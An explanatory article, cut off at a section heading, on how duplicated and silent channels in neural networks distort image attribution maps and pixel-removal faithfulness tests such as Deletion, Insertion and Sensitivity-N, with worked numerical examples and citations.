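# How redundant channels affect feature attribution and faithfulness tests on out-of-distribution inputs

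## Attribution maps, faithfulness tests and redundant channels

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single output of a neural network. An attribution method takes a trained network and one input and returns an attribution map, which scores each feature of the input by how much it contributed to the output. In an image, the features are usually pixels, and people view the map as a heatmap over the picture. Developers use attribution maps to debug networks, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a diagnostic network to its answer.

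Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction fell below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Users therefore want a way to test which map to believe. The most common kind of test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and checks whether the network's output falls. But the network never trained on images with holes in them. On such images, the output can start to depend on redundant channels, which are internal channels that made no difference on any training image. This can make a map look better or worse than it is.

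### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier receives a colour image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across these grids. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds the products. It then usually applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each filter produces one new grid, called a feature map, which shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly.

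A channel is one such feature map. In a fully connected layer, where each unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, a channel is a single unit. A channel is active on an input if any of its values is above zero.

Each layer takes the previous layer's channels as input. Near the end, the network typically averages each feature map down to a single number, and a final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A channel therefore affects a class score only through the weights that later layers place on it, and training sets those weights using only the network's outputs on training images.

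### How attribution methods score pixels

Write $f(x)$ for the output to explain, either the score or the probability of one class, and $x_i$ for pixel $i$ of the image $x$. The simplest map is the input gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient of the output with respect to pixel $i$ measures how fast the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Many implementations take the gradient's absolute value and call the result a saliency map.

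The gradient fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the only input there is gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the image:

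$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along half the line and 0 along the other half, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the whole change in the output. The attributions of Integrated Gradients always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Implementations approximate the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the line.

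A baseline is the reference value that stands for the absence of a feature. For images it is most often black. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that existing networks offer no way to remove a feature without retraining, so the evaluator has to feed in some number, which must itself be a legitimate input. A black pixel may therefore represent a missing feature or part of a black cat. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel exactly zero attribution, even if the network relies heavily on the cat's fur, because the pixel's difference from the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$, is zero.

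The choice of baseline also changes what an attribution measures. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns 1/2 to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Neither result is an error, because the first baseline differs from the input in both features and the second differs only in $x_2$.

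Occlusion skips gradients altogether. It covers a patch $p$ of the image with the baseline value and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ replaced})$$

Sliding the patch over the image gives a full map. The map depends on the size of the patch. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large.

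Grad-CAM works from the channels of a late convolutional layer. With $A^k_{uv}$ for the value of channel $k$ at position $(u, v)$ and $Z$ for the number of positions, it computes

$$L_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

The method weights each channel by its average gradient, sums the weighted channels, and stretches the resulting map to the size of the image. The map is coarse, and the final ReLU discards evidence against the class.

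Three further methods come up often:

- LIME switches parts of the image off at random, many times over, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which parts were on; the coefficients are the attributions.
- DeepSHAP compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input and passes the differences backwards, which approximates the Shapley value, a feature's average contribution over every order in which one could add the features.
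- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant until it reaches the pixels.

Several of these methods run the network on artificially altered images. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline uses darkened copies of the original, and occlusion and LIME use copies with pieces missing. The input gradient and Grad-CAM run the network only on the original image, which is safer. However, a gradient still reflects how the output would respond to a small step in any direction, including directions in which the training images never varied.

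### How faithfulness tests score maps

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, define an attribution's faithfulness as the degree to which the features it picks out match the ones that influence the network's output. This differs from whether the attribution looks sensible to a person. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the network recognises cars partly by the road under them, a faithful map highlights the road, which lowers its score on a test that compares the map with a hand-drawn box around the car.

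Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test without human judgement in it, and proposed the two metrics that are now standard. Deletion runs as follows:

1. Feed the network the original image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the few pixels that the map ranks highest to black, and record the probability again.
3. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is black.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

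A low area is good. If the map has found what the network relies on, the probability drops early and stays down.

Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in the same order, highest-ranked first, and measures the area under the same kind of curve. A larger area is better, because restoring the most important pixels first should raise the probability quickly.

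The gaps between methods on these metrics can be small. Petsiuk and colleagues compared their own method, RISE, with Grad-CAM on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the ResNet50 classifier. RISE had a Deletion area of 0.108 and an Insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. With margins this small, a modest disturbance from another source could reverse a ranking.

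Insertion starts from a blurred image because pixels added to a plain canvas form shapes with sharp edges, and the network may react to those shapes. If the first region to appear is oval, for example, the classifier may label it a balloon. Blur softens the edges. Deletion replaces pixels with black because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring barely changes the probability.

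Other researchers have not always followed this procedure. Zhang and colleagues start Insertion from a black canvas, as does *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022). The latter prefers Deletion because it starts from the original image and stays close to it at first, whereas Insertion starts far from it. This preference is only partly justified, since Deletion ends at an all-black image and the area under the curve includes those late steps too. The sorting order also needs checking, because Zhang and colleagues describe Insertion as adding pixels in ascending order of attribution. Taken literally, this would add the least important pixels first and make a high area a bad sign.

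The third metric, Sensitivity-N, tests the size of the attributions and not only their order. Ancona and colleagues began with an exact property. A map has it for a given $N$ if, for every set $S$ of $N$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with the features in } S \text{ set to the baseline})$$

When $N$ is the total number of features, this is the same as completeness. They proved that none of the methods they studied, including Integrated Gradients, occlusion and a version of LRP, can satisfy the equation for every $N$ unless the network behaves linearly. For example, if the output is the product $x_1 x_2$, setting either feature to zero lowers it from 1 to 0, and so does setting both to zero. Each feature's attribution would therefore have to be 1, but the two attributions would also have to sum to 1, which is impossible.

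The practical metric therefore measures how close the two sides come:

1. Choose a value of $N$.
2. Draw a random set of $N$ pixels, set them to the baseline, and record both the sum of their attributions and the change in the output.
3. Repeat this for about a hundred random sets.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the sums and the changes.

A higher correlation is better, up to a maximum of 1. Ancona and colleagues averaged it over a thousand inputs per dataset and varied $N$ from one pixel to about 80% of the image. A correlation below 1 doesn't prove that a map is bad, because a perfect correlation is impossible at some $N$ when the network is nonlinear.

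### Two causes of one output change

Each of these tests feeds the network an image with many pixels overwritten. Such an image is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike those the network trained on. An ordinary photograph with black pixels scattered across it is OOD even if a person can still recognise what it shows. In the artificial images that Zhang and colleagues designed, the background is a very dark grey, with a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour. Black looks almost the same to the eye, but it never occurs in those images, and their network treats it as something new. In images of handwritten digits on a black background, however, black pixels are normal, and blacking out a background pixel changes nothing.

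When the output changes after such an edit, the network may have lost evidence it was using, which is what the test is meant to detect, or it may be reacting to the unfamiliar input itself. Zhang and colleagues call this reaction the Unseen Data Effect. Sarpong and Commey describe it as extrapolation, since training does not constrain what the network computes so far from its data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection in 2017, when they wrote that a score might drop simply because the network had never seen such an image in training. They reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate side effects of altering the data, faults in the network and faults in the attribution method.

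The network's reaction to blackened pixels can make a map look more or less faithful than it is. If a map wrongly ranks the background highest, deletion blackens the background. The unfamiliar image can then disrupt the network and make the original class's probability collapse, which gives the map an excellent score. If a map is faithful but the black pixels happen to add to the original class's score, the probability stays high and the map scores poorly.

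In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show how much a faithfulness score can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. They scored three attribution methods on handwritten digits, using a metric on which lower is better, and then changed only the replacement.

| Method | Pixels replaced with random noise | Pixels replaced with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (input gradient) | 20.23 | 22.96 |
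| Kernel SHAP (a black-box estimate of Shapley values) | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

LRP moved from last place to first. The attribution methods were the same in both columns, so the difference in replacement must have caused the reversal. Neither column therefore measures the maps alone. The reversal does not prove that unfamiliar inputs were the cause, because noise and blur also remove different amounts of information.

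When a faithfulness test removes parts of an image, the score can reflect both the quality of the attribution map and the network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data. Standard metrics don't separate these effects. Some tests try to remove the second by retraining the network on edited images or by filling the gaps with realistic content.

### Duplicated, silent and dead channels

Redundant channels are one internal route by which an unfamiliar input can affect a network's output. A channel is redundant if the network could compute the same outputs on its training distribution without it. Two kinds of redundant channel matter for an evaluation.

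A duplicated channel is active on the training data, but its activations there can be recovered from other channels in the same layer. For example, a network might be trained only on grey photographs, in which each pixel's red, green and blue values are equal, with channel A copying the red value and channel B the green. A equals B on every training image, so the next layer could compute A + B, 2A or 3A − B with the same result, and training gives no basis for choosing between them. On a pure red pixel of strength 200, however, the three formulas give 200, 400 and 600. A channel also counts as duplicated if a combination of several others reproduces it.

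A silent channel is inactive on the training distribution but active on some other inputs. For example, if every training pixel has a brightness of at least 20, a channel that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(20 - \text{brightness})$ is zero on all the training data but rises to 20 wherever an evaluator paints a pixel black. The next layer multiplies that 20 by a weight that had no effect on the training error, because during training it was always multiplied by zero. The weight may still have its random initial value.

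A dead channel is inactive on every input. An example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-5 - \text{brightness})$, because brightness is never negative. The network does not need a dead channel either, but the channel can never mislead anyone, because no edit to the image can activate it. Someone who looks only at training images cannot tell a dead channel from a silent one.

The two harmful kinds of redundant channel respond to different edits. Black pixels activate the silent channel in the example above but leave A and B equal, since black has the same value in all three colours. Random noise drawn separately for each colour makes A and B differ. Deleting a silent channel leaves the outputs on the training data unchanged. But if the next layer computes A + B, deleting B halves the result, so the weight on A has to double to compensate.

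Terminology varies between papers. The "redundant channels" that Zhang and colleagues built into their network are silent channels, because they become active only on colours absent from their images. Papers on network compression often use "redundancy" to mean duplicated channels.

A channel is redundant only with respect to a particular dataset, so any claim of redundancy must specify the dataset. In a network trained on colour photographs, the red and green channels carry different information, and the network may need both. If the same network receives only black-and-white scans, one channel duplicates the other. Redundancy can also change with further training. If a developer adds images with blacked-out patches to the training set, the darkness channel becomes active and training begins to adjust its weight.

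This also limits a guarantee that users of Integrated Gradients sometimes rely on. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks receive identical attributions whenever their outputs are equal on every possible input, however differently the networks are built. Both Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient meet this requirement. But the guarantee does not cover two networks that differ only in how they use redundant channels, because they agree on the training data but may disagree on other inputs. Such networks can have the same accuracy and give the same answer on every ordinary image, yet receive different attribution maps and Deletion scores.

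## How redundant channels alter attributions and test scores: worked examples

Networks small enough to work through by hand show how far redundant channels can shift an attribution map or a test score. Each network outputs a single class score, taken before the softmax.

### Channels that are equal on every input

Suppose a channel A feeds the next layer through a weight of 1. A developer adds a channel B with the same incoming weights, so B equals A on every input, including blacked-out and random images. The developer then raises the weight on A to 5 and gives B a weight of −4. The next layer still receives $5A - 4B = A$, so the network's output stays the same on every input.

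Most attribution methods return the same map for both networks. Occlusion and LIME use only the outputs on edited images, and both networks give the same output for every input. Their input gradients are therefore also the same, as are their Integrated Gradients maps, which average gradients along a line. Deletion, Insertion and Sensitivity-N use only a map and the network's outputs, so any given map gets the same score on both networks.

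Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks computing the same function get the same map, a property they call implementation invariance. They reason that a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training can end at different weights that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point. A user would not want the explanation to depend on that starting point. The comparison is only fair if the method's settings stay fixed. For ordinary Integrated Gradients, the two networks must share a baseline. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which introduces a variant that follows causal relations between the features, proves invariance if both networks share the same causal graph.

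Grad-CAM needs a separate check because it uses the channels directly. If the original map contained the term $wA$, where $w$ is the average gradient for A, the new map contains $5wA - 4wB$, which equals $wA$ when $B = A$. The map stays the same because Grad-CAM adds the channels before its ReLU removes negative values. A variant that dropped the channels with negative weights before adding would keep $5wA$ and show A at five times its original strength.

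Grad-CAM is not implementation-invariant in general. If the network averages the last feature map over all positions, shuffling those positions leaves the average, and therefore the class score, unchanged, but it moves the highlighted region to another part of the image.

Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) change even with exact copies. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, describe a family of rules with two parameters, alpha and beta, for positive and negative contributions. With alpha at 1 and beta at 0, the rule uses positive contributions only:

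$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the later layer, $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the earlier layer, and $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight between them, with negative weights set to zero. Suppose channel A responds to pixel $p$ and contributes 1 to the score, while another channel responds to pixel $q$ and contributes 3. The score is 4, and the rule assigns 25% of it to $p$ and 75% to $q$. After the split into 5 and −4, the positive contributions are 5 from A and 3 from the other channel, so $p$ gets 5/8, or 62.5%, and $q$ gets 37.5%. The ranking of the two pixels reverses, although the network still computes the same function.

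Other LRP rules are less affected. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares several of them, including the gamma rule, on one fixed network. The gamma rule leaves negative weights unchanged and multiplies positive ones by $1+\gamma$. The epsilon rule leaves all weights unchanged and adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

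| LRP rule | Shares of $p$ and $q$ before the split | Shares after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | 25% / 75% | 62.5% / 37.5% |
| Gamma, with $\gamma = 1$ | 25% / 75% | 50% / 50% |
| Epsilon | 25% / 75% | 25% / 75% |

Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, LRP's epsilon rule equals the gradient multiplied by the input, which is implementation invariant. Their version of the rule includes each unit's bias in the sum it divides by. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) is therefore too broad in listing LRP among the methods that fail implementation invariance.

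DeepLIFT, the method that DeepSHAP builds on, has a different weakness. Its standard rule adds positive and negative contributions together, so it is unaffected by the split into 5 and −4. But it can change when a constant moves from one layer to another. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

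The networks $f$ and $g$ are equal on every input, and at (3, 1) both output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to the first input and −0.5 to the second in both networks. In $f$, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, but only half of that rise reaches the output, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the value rises from 0 to 1 and all of the rise reaches the output, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions at 2 and −1.

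Exact copies can spoil an attribution map, but the faithfulness test still measures the right thing. In the example with pixels $p$ and $q$, blacking out $q$ first takes the score from 4 to 1 to 0, a Deletion area of 1.5. Blacking out $p$ first takes it from 4 to 3 to 0, an area of 2.5. Deletion therefore correctly gives the reversed LRP map a worse score.

### Copies that separate on edited images

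The weights 5 and −4 are an example of weight balancing, a construction from *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019). It duplicates a layer's units and gives the two copies the output weights $(\theta+b)/2$ and $(\theta-b)/2$, where $\theta$ is the original weight and $b$ is any number. Setting $\theta = 1$ and $b = 9$ gives 5 and −4. *Frivolous Units* uses the construction to show that a redundant unit cannot always simply be deleted. The copies never differ, so $b$ has no effect on the intact network, but removing the second copy changes an output of 1 to 5.

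Duplicated channels in a trained network may agree only on the training data. If the activations are $a_1$ and $a_2$, the next layer receives

$$\frac{\theta+b}{2}\,a_1 + \frac{\theta-b}{2}\,a_2 = \theta\,\frac{a_1+a_2}{2} + \frac{b}{2}\,(a_1-a_2)$$

On training images the difference is zero, so the last term vanishes, but on an edited image the difference may not be zero. Suppose both activations were 1.0 on the original photograph and an edit lowers the second to 0.8. The mean activation is now 0.9, so an output of about 0.9 would be reasonable, but the actual output is $5 \times 1.0 - 4 \times 0.8 = 1.8$. If the edit lowers the first activation instead, the output is $5 \times 0.8 - 4 \times 1.0 = 0$.

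This error also affects occlusion maps. The edit raised the output from 1 to 1.8 even though neither activation rose. Occlusion therefore gives the edited region an attribution of −0.8, as if the region had counted against the class. If each copy had a weight of 0.5, the output would have fallen to 0.9 and the attribution would have been 0.1.

Random noise can cause this problem at every edited pixel by making the two copies differ. If the activations vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the output has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2 + 4^2}\,\sigma \approx 6.4\sigma$. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, it is about $0.71\sigma$, or one-ninth as large. The extra variation is unrelated to the evidence that the edit removed.

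A $b$ of 9 is an exaggeration. While the two activations are equal, the training error has the same slope with respect to both weights. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a little against this slope, so it changes both by the same amount. This adjusts their sum, $\theta$, but leaves their difference, $b$, at its random initial value, which is usually small because initial weights are usually small. With $b = 0.5$, the output in the example would be 0.95 instead of 1.8. Many training procedures also penalize squared weights, which shrinks $b$ further because the two squared weights add up to $(\theta^2+b^2)/2$. However, a wide layer may contain many duplicated channels, and their small errors can add up.

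Grad-CAM recovers A on a familiar image, whatever the value of $b$, because A and B are equal there and its sum $5A - 4B$ reduces to A. On an edited image, where A and B differ, it can go wrong in the same way as the output.

### A silent channel that black pixels activate

In this example, an image has four pixels. Two belong to the target object, and each adds 1 to the class score. The other two are background and add nothing, so the score is 2. The network also has a silent channel that activates wherever an evaluator blacks out a pixel. This channel adds $w_t$ to the score for each blacked-out target pixel and $w_b$ for each blacked-out background pixel.

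The two effects can differ even though the same channel causes both. A convolutional channel responds to a small neighbourhood, and a black patch makes a sharper edge in a bright object than in a dark background. A fully connected layer can also give different positions different weights. The silent channels that Zhang and colleagues built into their network connect randomly to the next layer, so the size and sign of their effects on the score were not planned.

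Blacking out one target pixel changes the score from 2 to $1 + w_t$, so occlusion gives that pixel an attribution of $1 - w_t$. A background pixel gets $-w_b$. Without the silent channel, the target pixel would get 1 and the background pixel 0.

We compare two maps on Deletion. The right map ranks both target pixels above both background pixels, and the wrong map ranks them below. With $w_t = 2$ and $w_b = 0$, the scores are as follows.

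| Pixels blacked out | Right order, no silent channel | Wrong order, no silent channel | Right order, with silent channel | Wrong order, with silent channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Area under the curve | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

A lower area is better. Without the silent channel, the right order wins by 0.5 to 1.5. With it, the wrong order wins by 2.5 to 3.5. For any two values of $w_t$ and $w_b$, the areas are

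$$\text{right: } 0.5 + 1.5\,w_t + 0.5\,w_b, \qquad \text{wrong: } 1.5 + 0.5\,w_t + 1.5\,w_b$$

The first is larger than the second exactly when $w_t - w_b > 1$. A target pixel truly contributes 1, so the verdict flips when the silent channel's weight on target pixels exceeds its weight on the other pixels by more than that contribution.

The channel can also distort the test by lowering the class score. With $w_t = 0$ and $w_b = -2$, blackened background pixels suppress the class, and the wrong order wins with a score of −1.5 against −0.5 for the right order. The error can also exaggerate a correct map's advantage. With $w_t = 0$ and $w_b = 2$, the right order scores 1.5 and the wrong one 4.5, a gap three times as large as the network's real evidence supports.

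A second metric does not help much if it relies on the same black pixels. Inserting pixels onto a black canvas produces the same images as deleting them in the reverse order. The right order therefore has an Insertion area of 2.5, equal to the wrong order's Deletion area, while the wrong order has an Insertion area of 3.5. Higher is better on Insertion, so the wrong order again scores better.

Sensitivity-N fails at the same threshold. Suppose the map is correct and gives each target pixel 1 and each background pixel 0. If a random set of $N$ pixels contains $T$ target pixels, the attributions sum to $T$ and the score falls by

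$$T\,(1 - w_t + w_b) - N\,w_b$$

For a fixed $N$, this is a straight line in $T$. For every $N$ from one to three, the correlation is +1 if $w_t - w_b$ is below 1 and −1 if it is above 1, so a perfect map can get the worst possible result.

The occlusion map can agree with these tests even when both are misleading. With $w_t = 2$ and $w_b = 0$, it gives the target pixels −1 and the background pixels 0, so it ranks the background above the target, and Deletion gives this wrong ranking a good score. Both measure the response to black pixels, so their agreement is no evidence that either has found what the network uses on ordinary images. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same fault. Each pixel affects this network's score separately, so the method gives each pixel the whole change in score between its real value and black, which is again $1 - w_t$ or $-w_b$.

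If the silent channel has the same effect everywhere, Deletion still ranks the two orders correctly. With $w_t = w_b = w$, the areas are $0.5 + 2w$ and $1.5 + 2w$, so the right order wins by 1. But if we take absolute values of the occlusion map, we compare $|1-w|$ with $|w|$, and the background ranks first once $w$ exceeds 0.5. Deletion also normally uses probabilities, which level off near 1, so the margin can shrink. Suppose there are two classes and the other one has a constant score of 0. Without the silent channel, the areas under the probability curve are about 0.61 and 0.80. With $w = 5$, both are above 0.98, and the right order wins by only about 0.0004, which is too small a margin to trust.

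The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so a silent channel that adds the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, therefore recommend that pixel-removal tests measure probabilities or accuracy rather than raw scores. Following this advice removes only the part of the effect that all classes share, and a channel that favours one class over another still changes the probabilities.

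### Gradients on familiar inputs

The silent channel is off on an ordinary photograph and stays off when a pixel changes slightly, so it contributes nothing to the plain input gradient. Duplicated inputs, however, can distort the gradient even on ordinary photographs.

Suppose two inputs are equal throughout the data, such as the red and green values of grey photographs, and take the network

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + w\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

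When $x_1 = x_2$, the output is $x_1$ for every $w$, so all these networks have the same training error and test accuracy. But the gradient is $(1-w,\; w)$. With $w = 0$ all the credit goes to $x_1$, with $w = 1$ all of it goes to $x_2$, and with $w = -4$ the gradient is (5, −4), the same pair of weights as in the weight-balancing example. Training fixes the sum of the two attributions at 1 but doesn't determine how that sum is divided between them.

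The gradient splits into two parts:

$$(1-w,\; w) = \left(\tfrac12,\; \tfrac12\right) + \left(\tfrac12 - w\right)(1,\; -1)$$

The first part is the response to changing both inputs together, as happens in the data, and the second is the response to making them unequal, which never happens in the data.

Integrated Gradients does no better in this example. Every point on the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) has equal coordinates, so the network never receives an unfamiliar input, but the attributions are still $1-w$ and $w$. They sum to 1 for any $w$, so if the duplication is between colours, $w$ doesn't affect a map that sums the attributions of the red, green and blue values at each pixel. It does affect a map that sums their absolute values, which gives 9 when $w = -4$.

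A deletion test cannot determine which division is correct. At (1, 1) with $w = -4$, setting $x_1$ to zero gives −4 and setting $x_2$ to zero gives 5, so the test confirms that $x_1$ is the more important input. With $w = 5$ the two results swap, and the test confirms that $x_2$ is more important. Two networks with identical outputs on the data therefore receive opposite maps, and both maps score extremely well.

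The gradient is arguably right, since it describes the function the network computes, including its behaviour on inputs that never occur. That is the relevant function for someone worried about deliberately manipulated images, but not for someone who wants to know which evidence supported an ordinary prediction, because $w$ played no part in that prediction.

An alternative is to define a missing feature by what the remaining features imply about it. Sarpong and Commey distinguish this conditional approach from the interventional one, which overwrites the missing feature with a reference value regardless of the others. In this example, overwriting with zero gives Shapley values of $1-w$ for $x_1$ and $w$ for $x_2$. In the conditional approach, knowing either input reveals the other, so each gets half of the difference between the output and its average, for every $w$. Even when $w = 0$ and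 the network ignores $x_2$, $x_2$ still gets half the credit. The conditional approach also requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another, which is hard for images.

Srinivas and Fleuret found that a model's gradients can change without changing its predictions, even when no inputs are duplicated. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score leaves the probabilities and training error unchanged on every input, because the softmax cancels it, but changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of $g$. Since $g$ can be any function, the resulting attribution map is arbitrary. The gradients of the probabilities stay the same, which is a reason to explain probabilities instead of scores. Even then, nearly equal training errors do not guarantee similar gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the training error. With $\epsilon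 = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the error changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10.

These constructions show what is possible, and ordinary training could in principle avoid it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that in one setting it does not. They studied a network with one hidden layer whose training data vary in only some of the possible directions. Gradient descent changes a unit's incoming weights only by adding multiples of training inputs. If every training input has $x_1 = x_2$, each step changes both weights equally, and their difference keeps its random initial value, just as $b$ does. Write $d$ for the number of input dimensions, $\ell$ for the number of directions in which the data never vary, and $k$ for the number of the $m$ hidden units that are active on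 an input. Then, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the part of the gradient that points in the unused directions has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With 1,000 inputs, half the directions unused and half the units active, this is about 0.35. The theorem covers standard random starting weights and a network that trains only its first layer. Real images also vary at least slightly in every direction. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variation, so training constrains the rest only weakly. Smaller initial weights or a sufficiently strong penalty on large weights reduces the leftover gradient.

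Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a trained network's gradient lies in directions that the data use. They generated handwritten digits from a model with ten adjustable quantities, so they knew the ten directions in which a realistic digit can vary at each image. They then divided the length of the gradient's component in those directions by the gradient's full length. A random vector would score about 0.1, the example network with $w = -4$ would score 0.11, and the one with $w = 0.5$ would score 1. The gradient of an ordinary classifier with over 99% accuracy averaged 0.31, so its component in unused directions was roughly three times as long as its component in used ones. The fraction rose quickly early in training and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. They also proved that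 a classifier can make no test errors and still have gradients entirely in unused directions on almost half of its inputs.

The fraction was much higher, 0.68, for a network that Bordt and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. This fits a later theoretical result in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023), which shows that if a network responds less to changes in unused directions than in realistic ones, its gradients lie approximately in the realistic directions. But adversarial training produces a different network, so it cannot correct the explanation of a network already in use.

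Srinivas and Fleuret tested maps from one network on another. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's mean value. The ordinary classifier kept more of its accuracy when the ranking came from a network trained with a penalty on large gradients than when it came from the classifier's own gradient. The penalised network contains no information about the ordinary one's leftover weights, so this suggests that much of the ordinary gradient had little to do with the classifier's accuracy. But the test still used edited images, and a silent channel could have influenced it too.

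## What happened in a hand-built network with a known answer

The worked examples show that a silent channel can reverse the result of a faithfulness test, but they don't show how real attribution methods and metrics perform. Testing that requires a network whose correct attribution map is known in advance. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of the theory, identifies the lack of such ground truth as the reason faithfulness is so hard to evaluate. Zhang and colleagues created the ground truth by building AttributionLab, a network in which they set every weight by hand and deliberately included silent channels.

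### Why a synthetic dataset is not enough

An easier approach is to design only the data. A researcher makes images in which a known object determines the label, trains a network on them until it is accurate, and checks whether attribution maps highlight that object. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* takes a similar approach, modifying existing datasets so that the correct attribution should be known.

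Zhang and colleagues object that a trained network need not use all of the designed features, or only those. They demonstrated this with a dataset of two images, one per class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Since both objects differ between the classes, a designer would count both as correct features. A network trained on these images reached 100% accuracy, and stayed there when given only the object at the edge, but did no better than chance when given only the central object. An attribution map that ignored the centre would have been correct for this network, but would have scored lower when compared with the designed features.

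The demonstration also relies on edited images, so the usual doubt about unfamiliar inputs applies to it. It still shows that the object at the edge was enough for a correct answer, but it is weaker evidence that the central object contributed nothing, because that object could have added a little to the score without being able to determine the class.

Designed data can still show that an attribution map is wrong if only one inserted feature predicts the label. An accurate network must then be using that feature, so a map that ignores it is wrong. When several features predict the label, accuracy can't show how much the network relies on each. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *XAI-Units* using the Rashomon effect, the fact that many different models can fit the same data equally well. They conclude that attributions derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only if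 the model is hand-built too.

Building the network by hand also helps to find the cause of a bad result. When an attribution method does badly on a trained network, the cause may be the method or some odd behaviour that the network learned. Lee and colleagues therefore pair each synthetic dataset with a small network that has one known behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. Their tests exposed a discrepancy in how a popular attribution library implements a method.

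### How the network works

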